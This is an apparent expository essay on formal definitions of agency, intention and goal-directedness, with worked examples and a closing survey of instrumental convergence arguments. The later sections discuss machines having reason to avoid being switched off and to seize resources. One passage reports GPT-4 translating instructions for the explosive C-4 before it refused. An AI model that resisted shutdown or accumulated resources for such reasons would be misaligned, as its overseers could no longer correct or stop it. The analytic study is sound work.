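*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and the mouse gets a utility of 1 for finding it and 0 otherwise. The diagram has an arrow from the mouse's choice to its position and another from its position to its utility. Going right has an expected utility of 0.75 × 0.9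 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 for going left.

In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) uses such diagrams to work out what an agent has an incentive to do. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if it can raise its expected utility by influencing that variable. The mouse has this incentive over its position. If it also leaves footprints that don't affect whether it gets the cheese, it has no such incentive over them. We can see this from the arrows alone, because no path leads from the footprints to the diamond.

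However, an incentive describes what would serve a given utility, and a real agent may not respond to it. No arrow leads from the diamond back to the square. Someone could draw the same diagram for a mouse that habitually goes right, wherever the cheese is. The arrows show how the action affects the thing wanted, while the person drawing the diagram assumes that the goal influences the action.

### Changing what actions lead to

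Kenton and colleagues also represent that influence by adding a second layer of variables, called mechanisms, each of which determines how an ordinary variable depends on its causes. In the example, the mechanisms are the chance of slipping, the chance that the cheese is on the right, and the mouse's decision rule. An arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the decision rule means that the mouse would adopt a different rule if the cheese were usually somewhere else and the mouse knew it. If the chance that the cheese is on the right falls from 0.9 to 0.1, going left becomes worth 0.7, so a mouse that wants cheese should switch. It should also switch if that chance stays at 0.9 but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it was trying to avoid.

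The mouse must be able to find out about the change. Suppose it plays many rounds and can learn only from earlier rounds. It can adapt if the experimenter moves the cheese in every round. But if the experimenter moves the cheese in only one round, after the mouse has settled on a rule, the mouse will go the wrong way however much it wants the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A thermostat isn't one either, because if somebody altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still turn it on whenever the room was cold. But designers who knew about the alteration would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as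 an agent. Similarly, most programs trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, count as agents only together with their training process. Once training ends, the program's policy stays the same even if its actions start to have other effects.

Whether a goal influences behaviour can depend on when we replace the goal. If the designer of a heating thermostat had wanted to keep rooms cold, she would have built something else. But if she changes her mind after building the thermostat, it will keep heating the room until she adjusts it.

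The same approach can test whether an agent values something for its own sake. Suppose a rat can press either of two levers. One rings a bell, which prompts a keeper to bring cheese. The rat learns which lever rings the bell, and if the experimenter swaps the wiring, it switches levers. It might want the bell only because it wants the cheese, or it might have come to like the bell. To find out, the experimenter tells the keeper to bring cheese at fixed times regardless of the bell, lets the rat learn this, and then swaps the wiring again. A rat that wants only cheese no longer has a reason to switch levers, so if the rat still switches, it values the bell itself. Kenton and colleagues also require that the response disappear when the levers no longer do anything, since otherwise the rat might be reacting to the rewiring and not to what it can achieve.

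This procedure provably identifies every decision and every utility in a system, but the proof needs strong assumptions. After each change, every agent must adopt the best policy available, and it must never switch between equally good policies without a reason. The experimenter must be able to set each causal link in any way and make the agent aware of it. Real rats and most programs are unlikely to meet these conditions.

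Moving the cheese changes the mouse's surroundings, not its goal. A mouse that follows the cheese behaves as we would expect if it wanted cheese, which is good evidence that this goal influences its movements. In the formal model, an experimenter could also change the goal itself, for instance by setting the utility of finding the cheese to −1. This would be harder to do to a mouse, though feeding it cheese until it was sick of it might work.

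### Securing the outcome in advance

Another way to break the link between an action and its outcome is to guarantee that the outcome will happen anyway. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) bases a definition of intention on this idea. An agent intends to cause an outcome by its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent once that other action was also guaranteed to cause the outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants, and they grow. She would no longer want to water them if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends her watering to make them grow.

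This test separates intended outcomes from side effects. Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. The garage is worth 3 to him and the insurance money 5, so he gets 5 by burning the garage and 3 by leaving it alone. If the insurer were going to pay him regardless, he would get 8 by leaving the garage alone, so he wouldn't burn it. This shows that he intended to collect the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed regardless, he would still get 5 by burning the garage and 3 by leaving it alone, so he would still burn it. This shows that he didn't intend to destroy the car.

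More generally, let π be the policy the agent follows and π′ one it could have followed instead. The agent intends a set of outcomes Y if, for some π′,

EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with Y fixed as it would be under π),

and no smaller set of outcomes would have the same effect. We need sets because people often act for several reasons at once. In another of the paper's examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and she also ends up on the charity's mailing list. Suppose each benefit is worth 2 to her and the donation costs her 3, so that giving is worth 3 in total. If one benefit were guaranteed, keeping her money would be worth only 2. If any two were guaranteed, it would be worth 4. Each benefit belongs to a pair that would remove her reason to give, so she intends each of them. Being on the mailing list doesn't belong to any such pair.

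Intention in this sense depends on what the agent believes. In one example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't run the pedestrian over in order to kill his uncle, because he didn't know the pedestrian was his uncle.

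The test can also distinguish between goals that lead to the same action. The loving brother and the creditor both gave the sister penicillin, but if the creditor were certain to be repaid whether or not she lived, only the loving brother would still have a reason to inject her.

Observers rarely know an agent's beliefs or utilities, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version of the definition, in which the observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent would respond optimally to every such intervention and follows π rather than π′ only when π is strictly better.

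They apply the behavioural version to CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. Other researchers had trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they placed the coin directly in front of it, the program kept going to the end of the level. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its policy. A program trained with coins in many different places did stop heading for the end once there was a coin in front of it. (To apply the definition fully, one would have to check every set of outcomes that includes getting the coin, which isn't feasible.)

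They also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They instructed it to get a user to say "banana", and it answered a question about breakfast with hints about a long yellow fruit. GPT-4 stopped hinting when the user's question already contained the word, but continued when the question contained "apple" instead. In another conversation, a user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. This is some evidence that GPT-4's first answer was aimed at getting him medical help, although these are single conversations, not a systematic experiment.

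One result doesn't fit so well. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused. According to the behavioural definition, GPT-4 had therefore intended him to know how to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with explosives until the user named them, which would put it in Louis's situation, or that the added sentence may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Either way, the sentence did more than secure the outcome, so it broke the rule that an intervention may affect the result only through the variable it is meant to change. Almost any sentence added to a language model's prompt could do the same.

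### Scoring a goal by how well it predicts behaviour

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that the result of the procedure in *Discovering Agents* depends on how we draw the diagram. When the mouse can see where the cheese is, the procedure identifies the mouse as an agent if we treat the cheese's location as a mechanism, but not if we treat it as an ordinary chance variable. The procedure also gives only a yes or no answer. MacDermott and colleagues propose a measure with degrees, called maximum entropy goal-directedness.

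The idea comes from Dennett's intentional stance, which we used earlier to predict where a hungry cat would go. Dennett holds that we are justified in attributing mental states such as goals to a system to the extent that this helps us predict its behaviour. This standard doesn't require us to find the goal inside the system. Kenton and colleagues were also inspired by Dennett, but they started from his description of agents as systems moved to act by reasons.

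To turn this into a number, we need to know what behaviour a goal predicts. It would be too strict to predict perfect choices, because an agent can pursue a goal clumsily. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success that some policy could achieve. For each level, they take the policy that achieves exactly that expected utility and is otherwise as random as possible. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) When the agent makes a single choice, these policies have the form

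p(d | s) = exp(β × EU(d | s)) / Σ exp(β × EU(d′ | s)),

where s is the situation, d is the action, and the sum runs over all available actions d′. The number β measures how strongly the agent favours better actions. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best action.

The score of a policy π for a utility function U is

MEG(π, U) = max E[Σ (ln p(d | s) − ln(1/n))].

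Here n is the number of available actions, the sum runs over the agent's decisions, E is the average over what the agent actually does, and the maximum is over the policies p from the previous step. The score is how much better the best of these policies predicts the agent's behaviour than random guessing does.

Suppose that the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, that the mouse can see it, and that there is no ice. Finding the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. The mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The policy that predicts this best does the same, which requires β = ln 2, or about 0.69. Its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. The average for random guessing is ln ½ = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable, so it scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69,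 the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that goes left or right at random scores 0.

Multiplying the utilities by a constant or adding a constant to them doesn't change the score. This is desirable because such changes don't affect an agent's preferences over lotteries. Simpler methods lack this property. If we fixed β at 1, the mouse that always gets the cheese would have an average log probability of −0.13 with the utilities above and −0.018 with utilities twice as large, so it would seem to pursue the second goal more strongly.

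The constant β can also be negative. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a negative β predicts its behaviour perfectly. The score therefore measures how unlikely it is that an agent's success or failure at a goal is an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that anyone who wants failure to score negatively can give the measure a sign.

If we don't know what the agent wants, we can compute the score for many utility functions and take the highest. An intermediate outcome can score as high as the outcome the agent ultimately wants.

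### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. At each step, the wind has a 0.3 chance of pushing the agent one square further up than it intended. The agent gets a reward of 10 on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else. For each policy, MacDermott and colleagues calculated a score for this reward. They also used a small neural network to search for the utility function over squares that gave the highest score.

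One experiment replaced a share of the optimal policy's actions with random ones. With a 10% share, the score was 2.4 for the actual reward and 26.1 for the best utility function found. With 50%, the two scores were 0.20 and 2.9, and with 90% both were below 0.1. Both scores fall as behaviour becomes more random, as one would expect. The large difference between them at 10% is probably due to the kind of mistakes the agent makes. The measure assumes that costly mistakes are rarer than harmless ones, but an agent acting at random is as likely to step off a cliff as to take a detour.

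In the other experiment, the agent always followed an optimal policy, but they made the task easier by adding more goal squares:

| Length of goal region | Score for the actual reward | Highest score found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the actual reward fell by about half because more policies do well at an easier task, which makes success weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing it. The highest score hardly changed. With four goal squares to choose from, the agent still went to the nearest ones, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its route better than the actual reward does. The search can miss the best utility function, which is presumably why its result in the first row is lower than the score for the actual reward.

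In this experiment we know which goal produced the behaviour, because the researchers derived each policy from the actual reward. But with two or more goal squares, a different goal scores higher than the actual one, so we can't tell from the score which goal the behaviour came from. The result also doesn't show that the actual reward had no influence. Replacing it with the narrower reward might well leave the route unchanged, but moving all the goal squares to the bottom left corner would change the route.

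### When actions cannot affect the goal

MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is zero whenever the agent's decisions have no causal effect on the utility. In that case, every policy has the same expected utility, and the most random policy with that expected utility is to choose completely at random. Assuming that the agent has the goal therefore predicts its behaviour no better than guessing.

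The name of this result, "no goal-directedness without causal influence", refers to the action's influence on the thing wanted. The football fan's score for his team's victory is zero because his scarf can't affect the match, but his goal still influences what he wears. The theorem would give a different result for a diagram of the world as he imagines it, in which the scarf helps his team.

A high score doesn't show that the goal influences the action either. The two men described earlier always end up with the least enjoyable holiday, one because a fault in his mind reverses the effect of his desires and the other because he picks the cheapest. Both behave exactly as someone minimising happiness would, so both get the highest possible score for happiness, even though only the first man's desires influence his choice.

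MacDermott and colleagues discuss two problems with their score. First, it depends heavily on which variables the utility function may refer to. If it may refer to the agent's actions, every policy without randomness gets the maximum score, just as a utility function for twitching fits the creature that always twitches. They therefore think that scoring a language model on the text it produces would not be very informative. Second, the score will be misleadingly low if an agent is working hard towards something that nobody thought to measure. They describe the score as the evidence that a set of variables provides, so a low score needn't mean that the agent has no goal.

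The other problem is that the score covers only the situations the agent actually gets into. Two policies that agree in almost every situation can get very different scores if their first actions lead the agent to different places. A goal may also predict behaviour well only because it is correlated with the agent's real goal in familiar conditions. For example, a mouse that follows the smell of cheese will seem to want the cheese until somebody separates the smell from the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring the score after interventions like those in *Discovering Agents*, or looking at what happens inside the system, but they leave both to future work. Their method also requires running many policies in the agent's environment, which may be impractical outside small simulations.

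### Why utility is not one more effect

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) leaves utility out of the causal graph and defines it as a function of variables in the graph. This avoids the impression, which influence diagrams can give, that utility is something the agent's action produces. Suppose one agent wants as many bicycles in the world as possible, and another wants as few as possible. If there are 1,000 bicycles, the first agent's utility might be 1,000 and the second's −1,000. The number of bicycles doesn't cause these utilities, because they consist of nothing else. Nobody could change either utility without changing the number of bicycles or that agent's utility function.

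The utility node, drawn as a diamond in an influence diagram, can't be what makes the agent act, because its value depends on what happens after the action. The number of bicycles there will be next year doesn't cause the agent to build one today. The cause might be a state that exists before the agent acts, such as a thought in a mind or a table in a program. To test whether a goal influences an action, we have to change that state.

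A utility function that assigns the same number to every outcome fits any behaviour. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that such a description makes no predictions, so none of them can be false. They call an agent non-trivial if its behaviour changes when its circumstances do. This criterion excludes the rock in the pipe, but it doesn't identify which goal an agent has.

One of their examples is a learning program with two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic tries to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and the actor tries to choose actions for which the critic predicts a high reward. Neither part is trying to get as much reward as possible, but together they behave as if they were. Changing the reward would eventually change how the actor behaves, but only if the critic could still learn. So we need to specify which system we are testing as well as which goal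 we are replacing.

### Utility functions fitted to language models

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues fitted utility functions to 23 language models, 18 of them open-source. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" or a 10% fall in global poverty, and made each model choose which of two outcomes it preferred. They presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would come out as indifferent.

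Since a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, they gave each outcome a range of utilities instead of a single number. The utility of outcome x follows a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the probability that the model picks x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For example, if the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick x about 84% of the time. The researchers chose the means and variances that best fitted some of a model's answers, then checked how well they predicted the rest.

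The fit was better for larger models. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a preference cycle, but in the largest models fewer than 1% did. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes. This held even when the lottery was a real uncertain event, such as an election, and the models weren't told the probabilities.

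These results show that the models' answers are orderly, at least when each answer is a single letter. To see whether the same utilities predict what a model does in other settings, Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time, so the utilities partly predict these models' answers to open questions. But the questions were still about imaginary situations, and a model might behave differently if it were carrying out a task.

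A model's answers to different questions can conflict. The pairwise choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues say that the model may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked directly. They take the pairwise choices to reveal its underlying values. They may be right, but the fact that a utility function fits those choices well doesn't show that the choices predict the model's conduct better than its denial does.

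The researchers also trained linear probes, which are simple formulas that read a quantity off a network's internal activity. In larger models, the probes recovered the utilities nearly as well as the original fit did. So the network contains information about how it will rank outcomes, which is evidence for something like an encoded goal. But a probe can find information that the network never uses, just as an engineer could still read the table in the penicillin program after someone had set the program to give the drug regardless of it.

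### What an intervention would add

One experiment in *Utility Engineering* did change a model. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly using profiles based on US census data, and trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to give the assembly's answers to the pairwise questions. On questions not used in training, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. In its answers to the open questions, the model picked the option with its highest fitted utility 36.6% of the time before training, and the option with its highest new utility 30.0% of the time afterwards.

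They interpret this as a sign that the model kept using its utilities after the training changed them. This is weaker evidence than directly replacing the goal would provide, because they trained the model on the same kind of answer they had used to calculate the utilities. Such training could change those answers without changing whatever guides the model elsewhere. The open questions are a better test, but to interpret the 30.0% we would also need to know how often the new answers matched the old utilities. If the new answers matched the old utilities just as often, the change in utilities would have made little difference to the open answers.

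A cleaner experiment would alter the internal activity that the probe reads. Suppose a model prefers receiving a horse to receiving a kayak. The experimenter changes the activity so that the probe's reading is higher for the kayak than for the horse, and checks that the model still correctly answers questions about what kayaks cost and what they are for. The model then has to spend a budget on a holiday for itself in a simulated world, where nobody asks it to compare the two. If it starts buying kayaks, the encoded ranking influences its purchases, at least compared with the ranking that replaced it. If it picks the kayak in pairwise questions but keeps buying horses, the ranking influences its answers and something else determines what it buys. If neither its answers nor its purchases change, the probe was probably reading something that the model doesn't use.

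## When do agents with different terminal goals act alike?

Someone saving for a house and someone saving for a boat both put money in the bank. If we swapped their goals, neither would do anything different this month, even though each saves only because of their goal.

Several writers on artificial intelligence expect agents with very different goals to act alike on a large scale. In 2008, Steve Omohundro argued that more space, time, matter and energy would help with almost any goal, and that most advanced AI systems would therefore try to acquire them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalised this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some instrumental goals make success more likely for a wide range of terminal goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The instrumental goals he proposes are staying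 in existence, keeping one's terminal goals, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. For example, a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi and one whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on an island would both have reason to avoid being switched off, since neither could then continue its task.

Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article from a reference website on AI safety, describes a traveller who finds giant metal pipes and superconducting cables on a distant planet. She can infer that somebody built them for a purpose, because moving energy efficiently helps with so many purposes. For the same reason, she can infer little about what that purpose was. If a paperclip maker and a diamond maker would both lay the cables, finding them isn't evidence for one maker over the other.

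Omohundro called these tendencies "basic AI drives". Bostrom thinks "drive" is misleading, since nobody has a drive to fill in tax returns, even though doing so helps people with many of their other aims. Arbital makes the same point with plane tickets. Everyone on a plane has a ticket, but they needn't like buying tickets. They wanted to go somewhere and wouldn't have bought one otherwise. The convergent goals are likewise dependent objectives, at least in an agent that chooses actions for their consequences.

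### A choice between paperclips and stamps

Suppose an agent needs a material that it can turn into paperclips or stamps, one unit for each. It can take 3 units in the first period, or wait and get 10 units in the second. It can use the material as soon as it has it. Here is what it should do with three different goals:

| Goal | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| As many paperclips as possible | Wait for 10 | Make paperclips |
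| As many stamps as possible | Wait for 10 | Make stamps |
| As many paperclips as possible in the first period | Take 3 | Make paperclips |

If we replace the first goal with the second, the agent still waits but then makes stamps. If we replace it with the third, the agent takes the 3 units but still makes paperclips. So the paperclip goal influences the second action compared with the stamp goal, and the first action compared with the goal of early paperclips. As with the brother and the creditor, whether the goal makes a difference depends on which action we consider and which alternative goal we compare.

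The stamp maker and the paperclip maker also act alike only in some circumstances. If the 10 units are gummed paper, which is useless for paperclips, waiting is worth 10 to the stamp maker and nothing to the paperclip maker, who should take the 3 units. An observer could tell the two goals apart by changing the material.

The choice also depends on how much the agent values additional paperclips. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the 10 units never arrive. An agent that values every paperclip equally still waits, because the expected amount is 0.8 × 10 = 8 units, which is more than 3. An agent that needs three paperclips and has no use for more takes the 3 units, since waiting would only add risk. Both agents want paperclips, but their goals differ enough to change even their first action.

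### When a means looks like an end

An observer who sees only the first action might conclude that the agent wants material. MacDermott and colleagues call such goals pseudo-terminal and prove a theorem about them using their goal-directedness score, which measures how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random guessing does.

Let D be the agent's decisions, T the target it may care about, and S some intermediate variables. Suppose that S blocks every path between D and T, so that once we know S, learning D tells us nothing more about T. Then

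MEG(T) ≤ MEG(S),

where MEG(T) is the highest score that any utility function over T achieves, and MEG(S) is the same for S. In other words, the behaviour looks at least as directed at the intermediate variables as at the target.

To see why, suppose the agent's only decision is whether to take 3 units or wait for 10. A factory then turns each unit into a paperclip with probability 0.9, however the agent got it. For any utility function over paperclips, we can construct one over material by giving each amount the average utility of what it leads to:

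U_S(s) = Σ P(t | s) × U_T(t).

If each paperclip is worth 1, then 3 units of material are worth 2.7 and 10 units are worth 9. The factory works the same way whatever the agent does, so every policy has the same expected utility under both functions. We can therefore make the same predictions by assuming the agent wants material as by assuming it wants paperclips, and the best score for material can't be lower than the best score for paperclips.

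The score for wanting a particular coil of wire can be higher than the score for wanting paperclips. Suppose the agent chooses between a red, a blue and a green coil. The red and blue coils each make 10 paperclips and the green one makes 3. The agent always takes the red coil, perhaps because it is nearest. If we assume that it wants paperclips, the best we can do is give red and blue a probability of one half each, for a score of ln 3 − ln 2 = 0.41. If we assume that it wants the red coil, we predict every choice correctly and the score is ln 3 = 1.10, so the agent appears to want red wire more than paperclips.

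The theorem requires S to block every path, and a mouse that can see the cheese and always goes to it shows why. The mouse has the maximum score for getting the cheese. Its position comes between its decision and getting the cheese, but its score for position alone is 0, because it goes left half the time and right half the time. A means looks like an end when the agent wants the same thing from it in all circumstances, and this mouse wants a different position depending on where the cheese is. Position doesn't block every path, since the cheese's location affects both where the mouse goes and whether it finds the cheese there. If we include the cheese's location in S, the theorem applies.

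In the paperclip example, the first action affects the number of paperclips only through the amount of material, provided that we hold fixed what the agent will do with the material. The second action turns the same 10 units into either paperclips or stamps, so it affects the number of paperclips even when the amount of material is fixed. The agent therefore looks like a collector of material only until it starts using the material.

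MacDermott and colleagues see an advantage in this result, because an agent directed at next week must also look directed at tomorrow, so researchers don't have to watch it for long to find evidence that it has goals. But that evidence may fit many different goals for next week. We would need an intervention, as with the rat and the bell, to find out whether the agent would still gather material that had no further use.

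### Waiting for ever

Gathering resources can also prevent an agent from ever using them. Suppose an agent starts with one unit of material, which doubles every period the agent waits. Turning the material into paperclips ends the growth. The agent also values later paperclips less, so one made t periods from now is worth gᵗ to it today, where g is its discount factor.

If the agent converts everything at time t, it makes 2ᵗ paperclips, which are worth 2ᵗ × gᵗ = (2g)ᵗ. The values for two discount factors are as follows:

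| Time of conversion | g = 0.6 | g = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 6.19 | 0.11 |

When the discount factor g is 0.4, the agent should convert its one unit immediately. When g is 0.6, converting now is always worse than converting one period later, so an agent that keeps comparing the two will wait forever and never make a paperclip. A stamp maker with g = 0.6 would also wait forever, so replacing paperclips with stamps would not change what the agent does. But the discount factor is also part of what the agent wants, and changing it from 0.6 to 0.4 would change the agent's first action.

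An agent that never converts gets 0, which is less than it would get by converting on any date, so waiting for ever doesn't maximise expected utility. An agent that commits to converting at time 20, for example, gets 1.2²⁰, or about 38. But no policy is best, because converting later would always yield more.

The agent that always waits also wrongly assumes that it will convert in the next period, which is why it values waiting at 1.2 times the value of converting now. If it knew that it would always wait, it would value waiting at nothing and convert now. But if it knew that it would convert in the next period, it would wait. It should therefore convert on a given date exactly when it would not convert on any later one. No plan covering every date can follow this rule. If the agent converts on some date, it must wait on every later date, but then the rule requires it to convert on the very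 next date. If it never converts, the rule requires it to convert on every date.

A deadline removes the problem. If the agent can't convert after time 10, it will convert then, because waiting longer would yield nothing. It can foresee this at every earlier time, so it waits until time 10 and makes 1,024 paperclips. The stamp maker waits just as long and makes 1,024 stamps. A risk of losing everything has a similar effect. If that risk is r in each period, converting at time t is worth (2g(1 − r))ᵗ. With g = 0.6, the agent should convert at once if r is more than one in six.

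Real resources also can't keep doubling for ever. Bostrom points out that the speed of light limits an agent spreading through space to polynomial growth in resources, for example with the cube of time. If our agent had t³ units at time t, converting would be worth t³ × 0.6ᵗ, which is highest at t = 6.

Bostrom uses the speed limit to ask whether an agent that discounts the future would eventually stop expanding. He thinks it wouldn't, because the discount shrinks the cost of a distant expedition by the same factor as the gain. His agent can serve its goal of making paperclips while it gathers resources indefinitely, so endless accumulation isn't by itself a sign that the goal no longer influences what the agent does.

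### The procrastination paradox

A machine can also put off a task for ever through incorrect reasoning, when it gains nothing from the delay. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows this in a model based on formal logic, where machines can rewrite themselves and must reason about their future versions. One naive way of reasoning about those versions lets a machine postpone an important task for ever.

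Suppose a machine has to press a button once, on any day it likes. On the first day it proves that tomorrow's version of itself will make sure the button gets pressed, so it does nothing. Tomorrow's version proves the same about the version after it and also does nothing. Every version relies on such a proof, so none ever presses the button.

Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about such chains of trust. The theorem concerns an endless series of theories that extend the standard axioms of arithmetic, in which each theory proves that the next one is sound, meaning that whatever the next one proves is true. It states that these theories have only nonstandard models, so they can't be true of the ordinary whole numbers, only of structures that also contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones.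 Roughly speaking, such a theory might prove that the button gets pressed on some day, although no one counting the days would ever reach it.

Forbidding the machine to trust its successors isn't a good solution. MIRI, the research institute where Fallenstein and Soares worked, explains in its summary of their paper that other naive approaches leave a machine unable to justify even obviously safe changes to itself. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb.

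The paperclip agent and the button machine fail for different reasons. The paperclip agent would always do better by waiting one more period and then converting, so there is no best date, and it never settles for a good one. The button machine has no reason to prefer tomorrow, but it fails to act today because it trusts an unsound chain of proofs. Both rely on a later self to act, and a known last day would help both because on that day there would be no later self to rely on.

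Neither of them has acquired a new goal. The button machine refers to its task in every proof. But if we deleted the task, the machine would presumably still leave the button alone, so having the task makes no difference to whether it presses the button.

### Is it easier to want resources for their own sake?

Yudkowsky argues in another Arbital article, *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals*, that pursuing resources as a means is only slightly harder than pursuing them for themselves. If it were much harder, one could argue that competition would leave only agents whose terminal goal is to acquire resources, because an agent that wants them only as a means has to keep checking that what it gathers serves its real goal.

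He describes a paperclip maker's plan as a chain of subgoals. To make paperclips, the agent must gain control of matter, which requires exploring space, which in turn requires building probes. Much further down the chain, it must lay rails for a cart of titanium, and further still, move a lever. No step can make the steps above it impossible. For instance, the probes are useless if building them uses up the fuel they need.

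An agent that only wants to hoard matter needs nearly the same chain of steps as one that wants to make paperclips, without the top step of making them. Each agent has to design probes, lay rails and keep its own plans from conflicting, and almost all the thinking goes into this work. Whoever lays the rails can mostly ignore what the titanium is for, so adding the paperclip step should take little extra thinking.

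Even if checking for harm took extra computation, the agent would have reason to do it. Yudkowsky supposes that an agent working towards a good future for everyone would need 5% more computation than one that only hoards resources, because it has to avoid harmful methods. It should still use the extra 5%, because if it saved computation by building a helper that only hoarded resources, it would never get those resources back.

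He uses chess as a comparison. Programmers could have built a chess program with separate goals, such as protecting the queen and controlling the centre, each pursued regardless of the rest of the game. The best programs instead look for the move most likely to win. They usually protect their pieces, but they will give one up if that leads to checkmate.

The paperclip maker likewise wants matter for making paperclips, not matter in general. Given a choice between 10 units of wire and 20 units of gummed paper that it can neither use nor trade, it takes the wire, while a hoarder takes the paper. It also gives up its wire when it is time to make paperclips. Arbital notes that an agent with a separate desire for resources might be tempted to keep them. The two agents may behave alike for years, but only the paperclip maker gathers matter because it wants paperclips.

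The 5% is an assumption, and nobody in this exchange has measured the overhead of checking. The argument is convincing for an agent that can plan far ahead, because such an agent already has to coordinate thousands of steps. It applies less to agents that can't. Arbital accepts that evolution gave humans a separate drive of curiosity, although a perfect planner would seek information only when it was useful. It also accepts that some ways of developing AI might have similar results.

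### How far does the convergence go?

Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments are informal, and later authors have tried to prove versions of them. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model a world divided into regions. The agent's total utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to each region's state, and resources from one region let it do more in the others.

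Suppose an agent doesn't care what happens in a certain region and can extract more resources from it than the extraction uses up. If those resources would let it do better elsewhere than it could without them, then every optimal strategy involves taking resources from that region. The result extends to an agent that cares somewhat about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there. For example, suppose the agent can achieve a utility of 100 in the other regions without these resources and 140 with them. If the state of the region can change its utility by at most 30, it will take them. If the region can change its utility by 50, the theorem no longer applies, and whether the agent takes the resources depends on its terminal goal.

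In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's toy example, each region is a string of zeros and ones. The agent wants ones in the regions it cares about. It can burn a digit for energy, which destroys the digit, or spend energy to flip one. It burns all the digits, or all but one, in a region it doesn't care about, provided the other regions contain enough zeros to flip. In a region it does care about, it turns nearly every digit into a one or burns it. The agent changes the region in both cases, but the region's final state depends on whether the agent cares about it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent is more or less omniscient, and that it stands outside its environment, which makes survival awkward to model.

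In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow argues that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he won't try to become one because it would take too much of his time and he would probably fail. Arbital similarly points out that buying a $20,000 ticket to San Francisco is better than doing nothing, but buying a $400 ticket is better still. A convergent means must therefore be better than the alternatives for most goals, not just helpful. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, a forthcoming philosophy paper, says that arguments about convergence first need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

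Gallow rejects the possible reply that acquiring resources would have little downside for a superintelligent machine, because a downside is something the agent doesn't want, and the machine's desires are supposed to be unknown. If it wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to collect resources or improve its mind would delay the milk.

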